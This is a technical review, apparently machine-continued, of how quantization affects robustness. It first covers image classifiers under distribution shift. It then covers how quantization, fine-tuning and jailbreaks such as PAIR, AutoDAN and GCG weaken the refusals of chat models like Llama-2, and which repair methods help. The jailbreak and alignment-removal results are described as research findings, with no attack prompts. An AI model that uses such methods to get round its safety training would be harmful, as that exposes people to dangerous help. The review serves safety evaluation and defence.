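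Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, looks for such valleys. At each step, the program moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest,

ε̂ = ρ · ∇L / ‖∇L‖

and computes a second gradient there. It then uses that gradient to update the original weights. Jiang and colleagues build on SAGM, a 2023 variant by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, which minimises

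L(θ) + L( θ + ε̂ − α∇L(θ) )

where θ stands for the weights and α is a small constant. The first term keeps the ordinary loss low, and the second keeps the loss low nearby as well.

In QAT, the program rounds the latent weights and computes the first gradient through the STE, then moves the latent weights by ε̂, rounds them again and computes the second gradient. The distance ρ is 0.05 for the whole network, or roughly 0.00001 per weight in a network with more than 20 million weights. Nearly all the rounded weights therefore stay the same, and only those whose latent values are almost exactly on a threshold change. QAT tends to collect latent weights at the thresholds, which may be why the second gradient was so erratic.

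### Two gradients for one step size

Simply adding SAGM to LSQ gave mixed results. It raised OOD accuracy on DomainNet at every precision tested and on PACS at 5 bits, but lowered it on PACS from 57.40% to 55.66% at 4 bits and from 54.35% to 50.60% at 3 bits.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the problem to conflicting gradients on the step sizes. Each step size receives one gradient from the ordinary loss and another from the loss at the shifted weights. In some layers, the two had similar magnitudes and opposite signs, so they cancelled and the step size stopped changing before either loss had reached its minimum.

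To find the affected layers, the team measures what it calls gradient disorder, the share of consecutive training steps between which a gradient changes sign:

δ = (number of sign changes) / (K − 1)

over K steps. If the signs are +, +, −, +, +, there are two changes among four pairs, so δ is 0.5. Normally a parameter near its best value has a gradient that keeps changing sign. A low disorder in the ordinary gradient means that it keeps pushing the step size the same way. If the step size still doesn't move, something else must be holding it in place.

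The remedy, called FQAT, checks the disorder of each step size's ordinary gradient at regular intervals, typically every 300 to 400 training steps on PACS. If the disorder has fallen below about 0.3, FQAT ignores that gradient until the next check and updates the step size from the flatness gradient alone. In one late layer, the step size then moved steadily in one direction for about 2,500 training steps before settling into small fluctuations. This supports the idea that the ordinary gradient had been impeding its movement.

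Other versions of the rule did worse on PACS at 4 bits. FQAT reached an OOD accuracy of 59.33%, compared with 57.20% when frozen step sizes never unfroze and 56.89% when it froze the layers with high disorder instead. These comparisons are only moderate evidence for the details of the rule, because they use one run each and repeated runs on PACS often differed by a point or two.

### Whether sharpness explains the loss

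FQAT improved OOD accuracy over plain LSQ in every setting. On DomainNet it reached 40.60% at 4 bits and 41.27% at 8 bits, compared with 40.95% for the full-precision network. Jiang and colleagues take this as support for their account, though in their formal proposition they claim only that sharpness "may contribute" to the loss.

The 8-bit result counts against the stronger causal claim that flatness merely restored what rounding had taken away. The 8-bit network beat the full-precision one by 0.32 points on new domains and by 1.35 in-domain (63.39% against 62.04%), so sharpness-aware training must have contributed something more. Researchers developed SAM and SAGM to improve full-precision networks, and SAGM in particular to improve them on new domains. The paper doesn't include the natural control, a full-precision network trained with SAGM and 50,000 extra steps, which might well beat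 the quantized one.

At 8 bits, FQAT also helped about as much in-domain (2.42 points) as out of domain (2.17 points). Freezing made little difference at that precision, since SAGM without it already reached 41.10%, which is within run-to-run variation of FQAT's result. The evidence for flatness is mainly plots of the loss surface, which show a flatter region around the FQAT network but don't measure how much of the OOD loss is due to sharpness.

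Flatness is more directly connected to tolerance of rounding, because rounding is a small change to the weights. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that averaging the weights of several language models from the same family produced a model with lower PTQ error than any of them, and their analysis suggests that flatter minima are the reason. That result concerns ordinary text, not new domains. The DomainNet results at most support using sharpness-aware training during QAT for image classifiers that will be deployed in unfamiliar settings.

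### Activation ranges that do not fit shifted data

An activation quantizer has a fixed range after training, and shifted data may not fit it. Suppose a 4-bit quantizer has a step size of 0.2, so its range is 0 to 3. If a corruption raises two activations to 3.4 and 4.4, the quantizer clips both to 3, and the difference between them is lost. A full-precision network with ordinary ReLU activations would preserve that difference. Shrinking activations can be just as damaging. If low contrast reduces values of 0.9 and 0.5 to 0.09 and 0.05, both fall below half a step and round to 0.

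DoReFa uses the same activation range for every network, while PACT and LSQ fit theirs to the training images. A narrow range allows smaller steps between quantized values, but activations from unusual images are more likely to fall outside it and be clipped.

The choice of quantization method seems to matter little in practice. The three 8-bit versions of ResNet18 scored 31.70%, 31.69% and 31.70% on corrupted images. They differed noticeably only on low contrast, where LSQ scored 31.72% and the others about 33.4%. Even that difference may come from retraining, because an 8-bit grid should be fine enough to represent the smaller activations that low-contrast images produce.

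Jiang and colleagues took a 4-bit DomainNet network and multiplied one step size at a time by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, to show that the step sizes had not converged. The experiment also helps test whether shifted data overflow the quantization range. If they do, a larger step size should help, because it widens the range. For the activations of one layer in the third block, a larger step size lowered accuracy on clip art from 60.21% to 59.93%, while a smaller one raised it to 60.47%. In the first block, neither change made a real difference. At least in these layers, a finer grid helped slightly more than a wider range. A fuller test would count the clipped activations in every layer on ordinary and shifted images, then widen the ranges without retraining.

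### QAT compared with PTQ

PTQ most clearly shows how rounding itself affects robustness. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues found that a 4-bit DeiT-small lost far more accuracy on low-contrast images than on clean ones, and they found a similar gap on PACS. Rounding the weights there left in-domain accuracy at 96.38% but lowered accuracy on sketches from 68.59% to 64.57%. At 3 bits, ImageNet accuracy fell by about six points, while average accuracy over four severe corruptions fell from about 34% to 12%. The researchers highlight the domains and corruptions with the largest losses, so these figures are not typical.

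Xiao and colleagues' ResNet50 lost less than a point on corrupted images after QAT, even with both weights and activations in 4 bits. This suggests that retraining can recover much of the corruption robustness lost to rounding, but the two studies used different architectures and different sets of corruptions. On PACS, by contrast, PTQ preserved in-domain accuracy and Jiang and colleagues' QAT did not.

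Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022) studied both methods in *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment*. They used TensorFlow Lite and CoreML, Google's and Apple's conversion tools for phones, at 8 and 16 bits. The test data included corrupted digits and CIFAR-10 pictures, wildlife photographs from new camera locations, and reviews from new websites.

PTQ had small effects in most cases, and it raised accuracy in almost 30% of the tests on digits and CIFAR-10. Its effects were less predictable under distribution shift. When CoreML converted a ResNet20 to 8 bits, accuracy rose by 0.36 points on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and by 1.98 under zoom blur, but fell by 2.67 under Gaussian noise. The original and quantized versions classified 181 of 10,000 ordinary images differently, and 754 with glass blur. Even at 8 bits, TensorFlow Lite lowered a DenseNet-121's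 accuracy on wildlife photographs by 19 points at familiar camera locations and 11 at new ones.

Hu and colleagues conclude that QAT produces more stable networks. In 10 of 12 comparisons, conversion changed the accuracy of QAT networks, on average, no more than that of ordinarily trained ones. For ResNet20 with CoreML at 8 bits, the average change fell from 0.89 points with ordinary training to 0.05 with QAT. With TensorFlow Lite at 8 bits, however, it rose from 0.20 to 0.77.

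Stability in this sense measures how much a network's accuracy changes when the tool converts it, not how accurate the network is on shifted data. A network can therefore lose almost no accuracy in conversion and still be less accurate than an ordinary network on corrupted images. Before conversion, the QAT version of ResNet20 was more accurate than the ordinary version on only 5 of 20 CIFAR-10 test sets, though QAT made a network for digits more accurate on 12 of 17.

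### A proof for linear models

Deng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Model Adaptation for Quantized Neural Networks*, argue that quantization always makes a network more sensitive to shift, and offer a proof for linear models. The full-precision model is y = Wx, and the correct answer is Wx plus random noise. A shift adds a random disturbance δ to the input. The proof makes these assumptions:

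- The inputs x follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero.
- The disturbance δ has mean zero and is independent of x.
- The weights lie between −a and a, and rounding them to n bits gives independent errors with mean zero that are unrelated to the inputs.
- Nobody retrains the model after rounding, and activations stay in full precision.

With n bits, the grid spacing is 2a/(2ⁿ − 1). A rounding error is equally likely to lie anywhere within half a step of zero, so its variance is the squared spacing divided by 12:

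σ² = a² / ( 3(2ⁿ − 1)² )

The full-precision model's squared error on shifted data has two parts, the noise in the answers and the effect of δ passing through W. The rounded model has both of these and also passes x and δ through its rounding errors. The cross terms average to zero, which leaves

ΔL = m · σ² · ( total variance of x + total variance of δ )

where m is the number of outputs. The added loss is always positive, and it grows roughly fourfold for each bit removed.

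The result is correct but less relevant to shift than it seems, because the term with x is there even without any shift, so rounding raises the expected loss on ordinary data too. Only the term with δ represents extra sensitivity to shift, and it is usually small. Suppose δ has the same variance in every direction and the typical weight is a fifth of the maximum. Rounding then increases the model's response to the shift, measured as the rise in squared error, by about 0.01% at 8 bits, 4% at 4 bits and 93% at 2 bits.

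Low contrast scales the input x to cx, with c below 1, which breaks the assumption that δ is independent of x. In the linear model, the loss from rounding then falls to c² times its value on clean data, so rounding should matter less at low contrast. But DeiT-small lost more at low contrast than on any of the noise corruptions reported.

The assumptions also exclude QAT. Under them, the full-precision weights generate the correct answers, so no other weights can do better on average, and rounding errors are random. QAT adjusts the weights so that their rounding errors partly cancel on the training data, and the resulting weights can be better than the full-precision ones.

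### Adapting a quantized network after deployment

Deng and colleagues also propose a way to recover accuracy under shift without retraining in advance. Test-time adaptation adjusts a network while it processes new, unlabelled data. Most methods need backpropagation, which low-precision chips often don't support and which takes a lot of memory. Their method, ZOA, estimates the gradient from two forward passes instead. The program runs the network once with the current parameters θ and once with a small random change cε, and estimates the gradient for each parameter as

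[ L(θ + cε) − L(θ) ] / (cε)

The loss L needs no labels. It is lower when the network's predictions are confident and its activations have means and spreads similar to those on ordinary images. ZOA also stores what it has learned about earlier conditions and reuses it when those conditions return.

The team tested networks quantized by PTQ on the most severe level of ImageNet-C. The accuracy of an 8-bit vision transformer, ViT-B, rose from 54.2% to 59.7% in the first pass through the corruptions and to 62.8% in the tenth. A version with 4-bit weights and activations improved from 48.0% to 53.4%. An 8-bit ResNet-50 improved from 18.3% to 35.0%, but just recomputing the batch normalization statistics on the test images raised its accuracy to 31.6%.

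Most of this improvement offsets the corruption, not the quantization. The full-precision ViT-B scored 55.5% without adaptation, so 8-bit rounding had lowered the score by 1.3 points, while ZOA raised it by 8.6. Full-precision networks can adapt too. One method that uses backpropagation brought the same transformer to 61.7% when the network was reset after each type of corruption, but to only 34.0% when changes accumulated. ZOA did not have this problem over ten rounds, which makes it attractive for devices that run for a long time. However, it adapts to batches of 64 images and needs activation statistics from a small set of ordinary images.

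## Language models and resistance to harmful requests

After a chat model has learned to predict text, developers train it to refuse requests for dangerous help, such as instructions for making a weapon. This training is called safety alignment. Quantization can weaken the refusals while barely changing the quality of ordinary answers.

The image experiments measured whether a network's answer stayed the same when researchers changed its input. Most tests of refusal instead send the model plainly harmful requests, unaltered, and measure the share it complies with. This share is called the attack success rate, and lower is better. It measures whether the model has kept a trained behaviour, so the closest parallel among the image networks is the adversarially trained classifier, which lost its robustness when researchers retrained it on clean images. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to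 get around a refusal, are more like adversarial attacks.

### Refusal rates after quantization-aware training

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, tested two chat models, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-7B-Instruct. They used AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, and compared four ways of quantizing:

- LLM-QAT retrains all the weights with quantization simulated.
- AQLM is a PTQ method that stores groups of weights as sums of shared vectors, with some fine-tuning.
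- AWQ is a PTQ method that rescales the weights before rounding and needs no fine-tuning.
- QLoRA freezes the quantized weights and trains small matrices, called adapters, that the program adds to them.

At full precision, the attack success rate was 0.3% for Llama and 9.2% for Gemma. After 4-bit LLM-QAT on harmless conversations, it rose to 16.9% for Llama and 20.7% for Gemma. At 8 bits, the rates were 15.1% and 18.4%. The table gives the Llama results at four bit-widths.

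| Attack success rate, Llama-2-7B-Chat (%) | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-QAT | 15.1 | 16.9 | 25.4 | 36.9 |
| AQLM | 17.1 | 18.5 | 28.6 | 40.1 |
| AWQ | 10.5 | 17.4 | 29.5 | 38.6 |
| QLoRA | 41.7 | 42.3 | 67.3 | 82.0 |

A developer could easily miss this change. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, Llama's score rose from 6.65 to 6.71 and Gemma's from 6.25 to 6.28 after 4-bit LLM-QAT. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to an older model's, Llama's score fell from 71.37% to 66.54% and Gemma's from 66.53% to 62.85%, although the paper reports a loss of usefulness of less than 2%.

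### Whether retraining is the cause

The small difference between 8 and 4 bits suggests that rounding did not cause most of the increase. LLM-QAT raised Llama's rate by 14.8 points at 8 bits and 16.6 at 4 bits, and Gemma's by 9.2 and 11.5, even though the 8-bit grid is much finer. If the test used all 520 instructions, a rate near 16% has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, so chance could explain much of the difference. Rounding clearly matters below 4 bits, where the rate more than doubles.

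Retraining is the likely cause, since it happened at both bit-widths. Training on harmless conversations rewards helpful answers and does nothing to maintain refusals. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, describe the same effect in ordinary fine-tuning, which can remove safety alignment even when the data contain nothing harmful.

Chen and colleagues report full-precision runs for harmful data, meaning training examples that pair harmful requests with compliant answers, but no full-precision control for the harmless data.

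| Attack success rate, Llama-2-7B-Chat (%) | 10 harmful examples | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 50.0 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| LLM-QAT, 8 bits | 65.4 | 88.3 | 87.2 |
| LLM-QAT, 4 bits | 71.2 | 92.6 | 93.8 |

With ten harmful examples, 4-bit LLM-QAT raised the rate by 70.9 points. Full-precision training alone raised it by 49.7 points, which leaves 21.2 for quantization. For Gemma, full-precision training added 33.1 points and quantization added 10.6. If the full-precision runs used comparable settings, retraining accounts for roughly 70% to 75% of the damage. That share may not hold for harmless data, because fine-tuning on harmful examples directly trains the model to comply.

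Estimates of how often a full-precision Llama-2-7B-Chat complies with harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning vary widely. In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) found that it complied with only 3.07% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and with 40.38% when 5% of the training data were harmful. An entry in the vulnerability database of Promptfoo, a maker of testing tools for language models, gives about 16% after standard fine-tuning on Alpaca or a similar dataset, and lists the same Llama model among those affected. Retraining would explain nearly all of the LLM-QAT result if the missing control complied with 16% of harmful requests, but very little if it complied with 3%.

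*Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that quantized models stop refusing harmful requests much more readily during fine-tuning than full-precision models do. It attributes this to rounding, which first shifts the model away from its safe behaviour and then distorts the path that training takes. Retraining probably caused much of the harm in the LLM-QAT models, but rounding and retraining may interact, so their effects may not simply add up.

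The results for 8-bit PTQ fit the retraining explanation poorly. AWQ involves no retraining, yet at 8 bits Llama's attack success rate was 10.5%, more than 30 times the original rate. With LLM.int8(), another 8-bit PTQ method, it was 19.2%. Other researchers have not found such large effects at 8 bits. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) found that Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, complied with 14.67% of unsafe requests at 16 bits and 13.33% at 8. Llama-2 may be more fragile, but Chen and colleagues' testing method could also have inflated the increase.

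### Problems with the comparison

The system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's request, may have inflated the increase. For models retrained on harmless data, the prompt included the sentence "Make sure you always execute users' instructions." The appendix describes tests of the original models with prompts designed to produce safe answers. If the 0.3% baseline came from those tests, part of the increase is due to the prompt, not quantization.

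The amount of training is also unclear. The paper describes each assisting dataset, including the harmless one, as ten examples. One pass through ten conversations is very little retraining, and it would be surprising if it did this much damage. But the caption of a related experiment mentions one pass through UltraChat_200k, a far larger collection. Retraining is a much more likely cause of the damage if the models were trained on that collection.

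The paper's main comparison uses a different attack for AWQ than for the other three methods. For each request, the model produces 49 answers under varied sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random its word choice is. GPT-4 then picks the answer with the highest score. Under this attack, the success rate was 42.4% for the 4-bit AWQ version of Llama and 25.1% for the full-precision model at the same sampling setting, so quantization added about 17 points. Comparing the AWQ result with the 0.3% baseline instead would overstate the increase as 42 points. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, point out that safety tests usually treat quantization and sampling temperature as fixed details, although deployments often change both.

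QLoRA fine-tunes a model that has already been quantized, so it is not QAT in the sense used for the image networks. Its base weights stay frozen, so there are no latent weights for an STE to update. LLM-QAT is closer to standard QAT, but Liu and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a "data-free" method, so its results with outside conversations may not represent its intended use.

Some figures in the text also differ from those in the tables. For 4-bit LLM-QAT on directly harmful data, the text gives attack success rates of 83.7% for Llama and 67.5% for Gemma, while the table gives 71.2% and 52.9%. If the text's figures are correct, quantization accounts for a larger share of the damage.

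### The dispute over QAT and PTQ

Chen and colleagues conclude that QAT generally preserves safety better than PTQ as long as the training data are harmless. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) review the same literature and conclude that QAT tends to degrade safety, while the evidence on PTQ is mixed. They cite in support the paper by Chen and colleagues, who argue the opposite.

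Much of the disagreement comes from whether QLoRA counts as QAT. At 4 bits, the attack success rate on Llama was 16.9% for LLM-QAT, compared with 17.4% and 18.5% for the PTQ methods AWQ and AQLM, differences too small to rank the methods. QAT looks much worse than PTQ only if QLoRA is included, because its rate was 42.3%. At 8 bits AWQ did better than LLM-QAT, so QAT has no consistent advantage even when QLoRA is excluded.

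*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest support for the view that QAT is worse. The first version covered only PTQ. A revised version covers 66 quantized models and reports that QLoRA and training with an STE produced less safe models than PTQ did. This is the more relevant finding for standard QAT, but it could still depend on the retraining data, as it did for Chen and colleagues.

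*HarmLevelBench* (Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis, 2024) compares two post-training quantization (PTQ) methods, AWQ and GPTQ, but mislabels AWQ as quantization-aware training (QAT). AWQ never retrains the model, so the study contains no QAT model and cannot support either side. Several papers nevertheless cite it as evidence on whether QAT preserves robustness, and Chen and colleagues repeat the mistake by describing it as a test of one PTQ and one QAT method.

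The study by Belkhiter and colleagues is still useful evidence on jailbreaks. They wrote 56 harmful questions and put them to Vicuna-13B, a chat model based on Llama, and human reviewers judged the answers. Of the attacks in the table, PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request, AutoDAN searches automatically for an effective prompt, and GCG uses gradients to find a string of text that triggers compliance.

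| Successful requests, Vicuna-13B (%) | Original model | AWQ, attacked directly | AWQ, prompts made on the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 33.9 | 44.6 | 44.6 |
| PAIR | 94.6 | 85.7 | 66.1 |
| AutoDAN | 100 | 92.9 | 71.4 |
| GCG | 92.9 | 66.1 | 42.9 |

Quantization made the model more likely to answer plain harmful questions but harder to jailbreak, especially with prompts developed on the original model. The quantized model answered six more of the 56 plain questions. The lower success rate of transferred prompts resembles the weak transfer of pixel attacks between bit-widths and offers just as little protection. The results also depend heavily on the judge. Human reviewers counted 42.9% of the GCG prompts transferred to the AWQ model as successful, while an automatic GPT judge rated 62.5% as full compliance.

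Differences among PTQ methods can be larger than any gap between PTQ and QAT. In the first version of their paper, Kharinaev and colleagues compared 4-bit methods on 1,067 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered safely 93.1% of the time in full precision, 93.3% with QUIK and 89.5% with AWQ. The order of the two methods was reversed for Mistral-7B, which answered safely 84.8% of the time in full precision, 76.4% with QUIK and 83.1% with AWQ. Agnihotri and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B complied with 11.00% of unsafe requests after AWQ and 19.00% after a different 4-bit method. Comparing one PTQ method with one QAT method on one model therefore provides little evidence about the two approaches in general.

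Very low precision makes resistance to harmful requests harder to measure, because a damaged model may neither refuse nor help. With 4-bit weights, the smaller Qwen3-1.7B appeared to comply with 77.56% of unsafe requests, up from 56.67%, but 42% of its answers were repetitive and incoherent, compared with 3% at 16 bits. A rise in attack success rate can therefore partly reflect a model's lost ability to write a refusal.

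### Ways to preserve refusals

Researchers have tried to protect refusals before, during and after quantization. *Q-resafe* repairs a model that has already been quantized. For each prompt, it collects one answer from the original model and one from the quantized model, then trains the quantized model to prefer the original's answer. It does this with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way of training on pairs of better and worse answers. The original model acts as a teacher, much like the adversarially trained teacher in the image experiments.

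To save computation, the program updates only the weights that matter most for safety. It scores each weight by

|W · ∂L/∂W|

which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. The table shows the results for 4-bit Llama models, with supervised fine-tuning on safety data as a simpler alternative.

| Repair method | After LLM-QAT: success rate (%) / GPU hours | After QLoRA: success rate (%) / GPU hours |
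|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.4 / 8.4 | 26.9 / 3.4 |
| DPO on all weights | 1.5 / 9.6 | 2.4 / 3.8 |
| Q-resafe | 1.6 / 1.2 | 2.4 / 1.2 |

Ordinary DPO restored refusals as well as Q-resafe did, so the improvement probably comes mostly from the preference data, and choosing which weights to update mainly saves time. Updating too few weights, however, makes the model less safe. In a separate test, attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time after the top 60% of weights were updated, but 13.9% of the time after only the top 20% were.

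Another approach keeps the safety-critical weights in 16 bits and rounds the rest, with no retraining. Al Hakim and colleagues choose weights that strongly affect the loss on safety data but not the loss on general text. Chen and colleagues tried a similar method with AWQ. It lowered the sampling attack's success rate on the 4-bit Llama from 42.4% to 25.0%, compared with 25.1% at full precision. This is good evidence that rounding particular weights caused that model's drop in refusals. Such a method can at best restore the original model's refusals.

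Tan and colleagues add a safety loss to PTQ itself. They first train a simple linear classifier on each layer of the original model to tell harmless requests from harmful ones by their activations. When they quantize a fine-tuned version, they choose the scaling and clipping settings to minimise

- ‖Wh − Ŵĥ‖² for harmless requests, which keeps the layer's output close to its unrounded value
- λ · log(1 + exp(−(wᵀĥ + b))) for harmful requests, which pushes the activations to the harmful side of the classifier's boundary

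Here h is the layer's input, ĥ and Ŵ are the rounded input and weights, w and b define the classifier, and λ sets the strength of the safety term. The method reduced compliance with harmful requests from 40.38% to 7.88% at 8 bits for a Llama model fine-tuned on data that were 5% harmful. It requires examples of harmful requests but not safe answers to them.

*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a quantization method that needs no safety data. Its loss moves the quantized model's word probabilities towards those of the safety-trained model and away from those of the model before safety training. Llama-3.1-8B, quantized this way to 4-bit weights and activations, scored 60.1% on SafetyBench, compared with 57.5% using the best competing method and 62.6% in full precision.

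SafetyBench is a poor test of refusal because it consists of multiple-choice questions about safety. Kharinaev and colleagues ran it on a version of Llama-3.1-8B from which researchers had removed the tendency to refuse. That version scored 73.9%, the same as the original, while its share of safe answers to open-ended questions fell from 93.1% to 63.3%. The gain Wee and colleagues report therefore does not show that their model refuses more harmful requests.

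Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, refine the model after ordinary safety training and before quantization. They use the safety loss measured at randomly shifted weights and concentrate on the layers where noise or rounding does the most harm. They aim to flatten the loss around the trained weights, which should help with post-training quantization but perhaps less with quantization-aware training, because the weights can move further.

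The remedies most relevant to QAT address fine-tuning as well as rounding. *Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning* sets the adapters' starting values to offset the initial loss of safety, then corrects the model again after training. Le, in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, projects the quantized parameters back towards directions associated with safe behaviour. Chen and colleagues leave QAT with a built-in safety objective to future work. The simplest version would add harmful requests to the QAT data, with the original model's refusals as the target answers, so that the training loss would favour keeping those refusals.

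A developer who releases a QAT model needs to test refusals on the quantized version, since neither MT-Bench nor the original model's safety results would show whether it had become less likely to refuse harmful requests. The developer should test the original model and the retrained full-precision control with the same system prompts and sampling settings as the quantized version, and should also report the share of incoherent answers and the results of direct jailbreaks.
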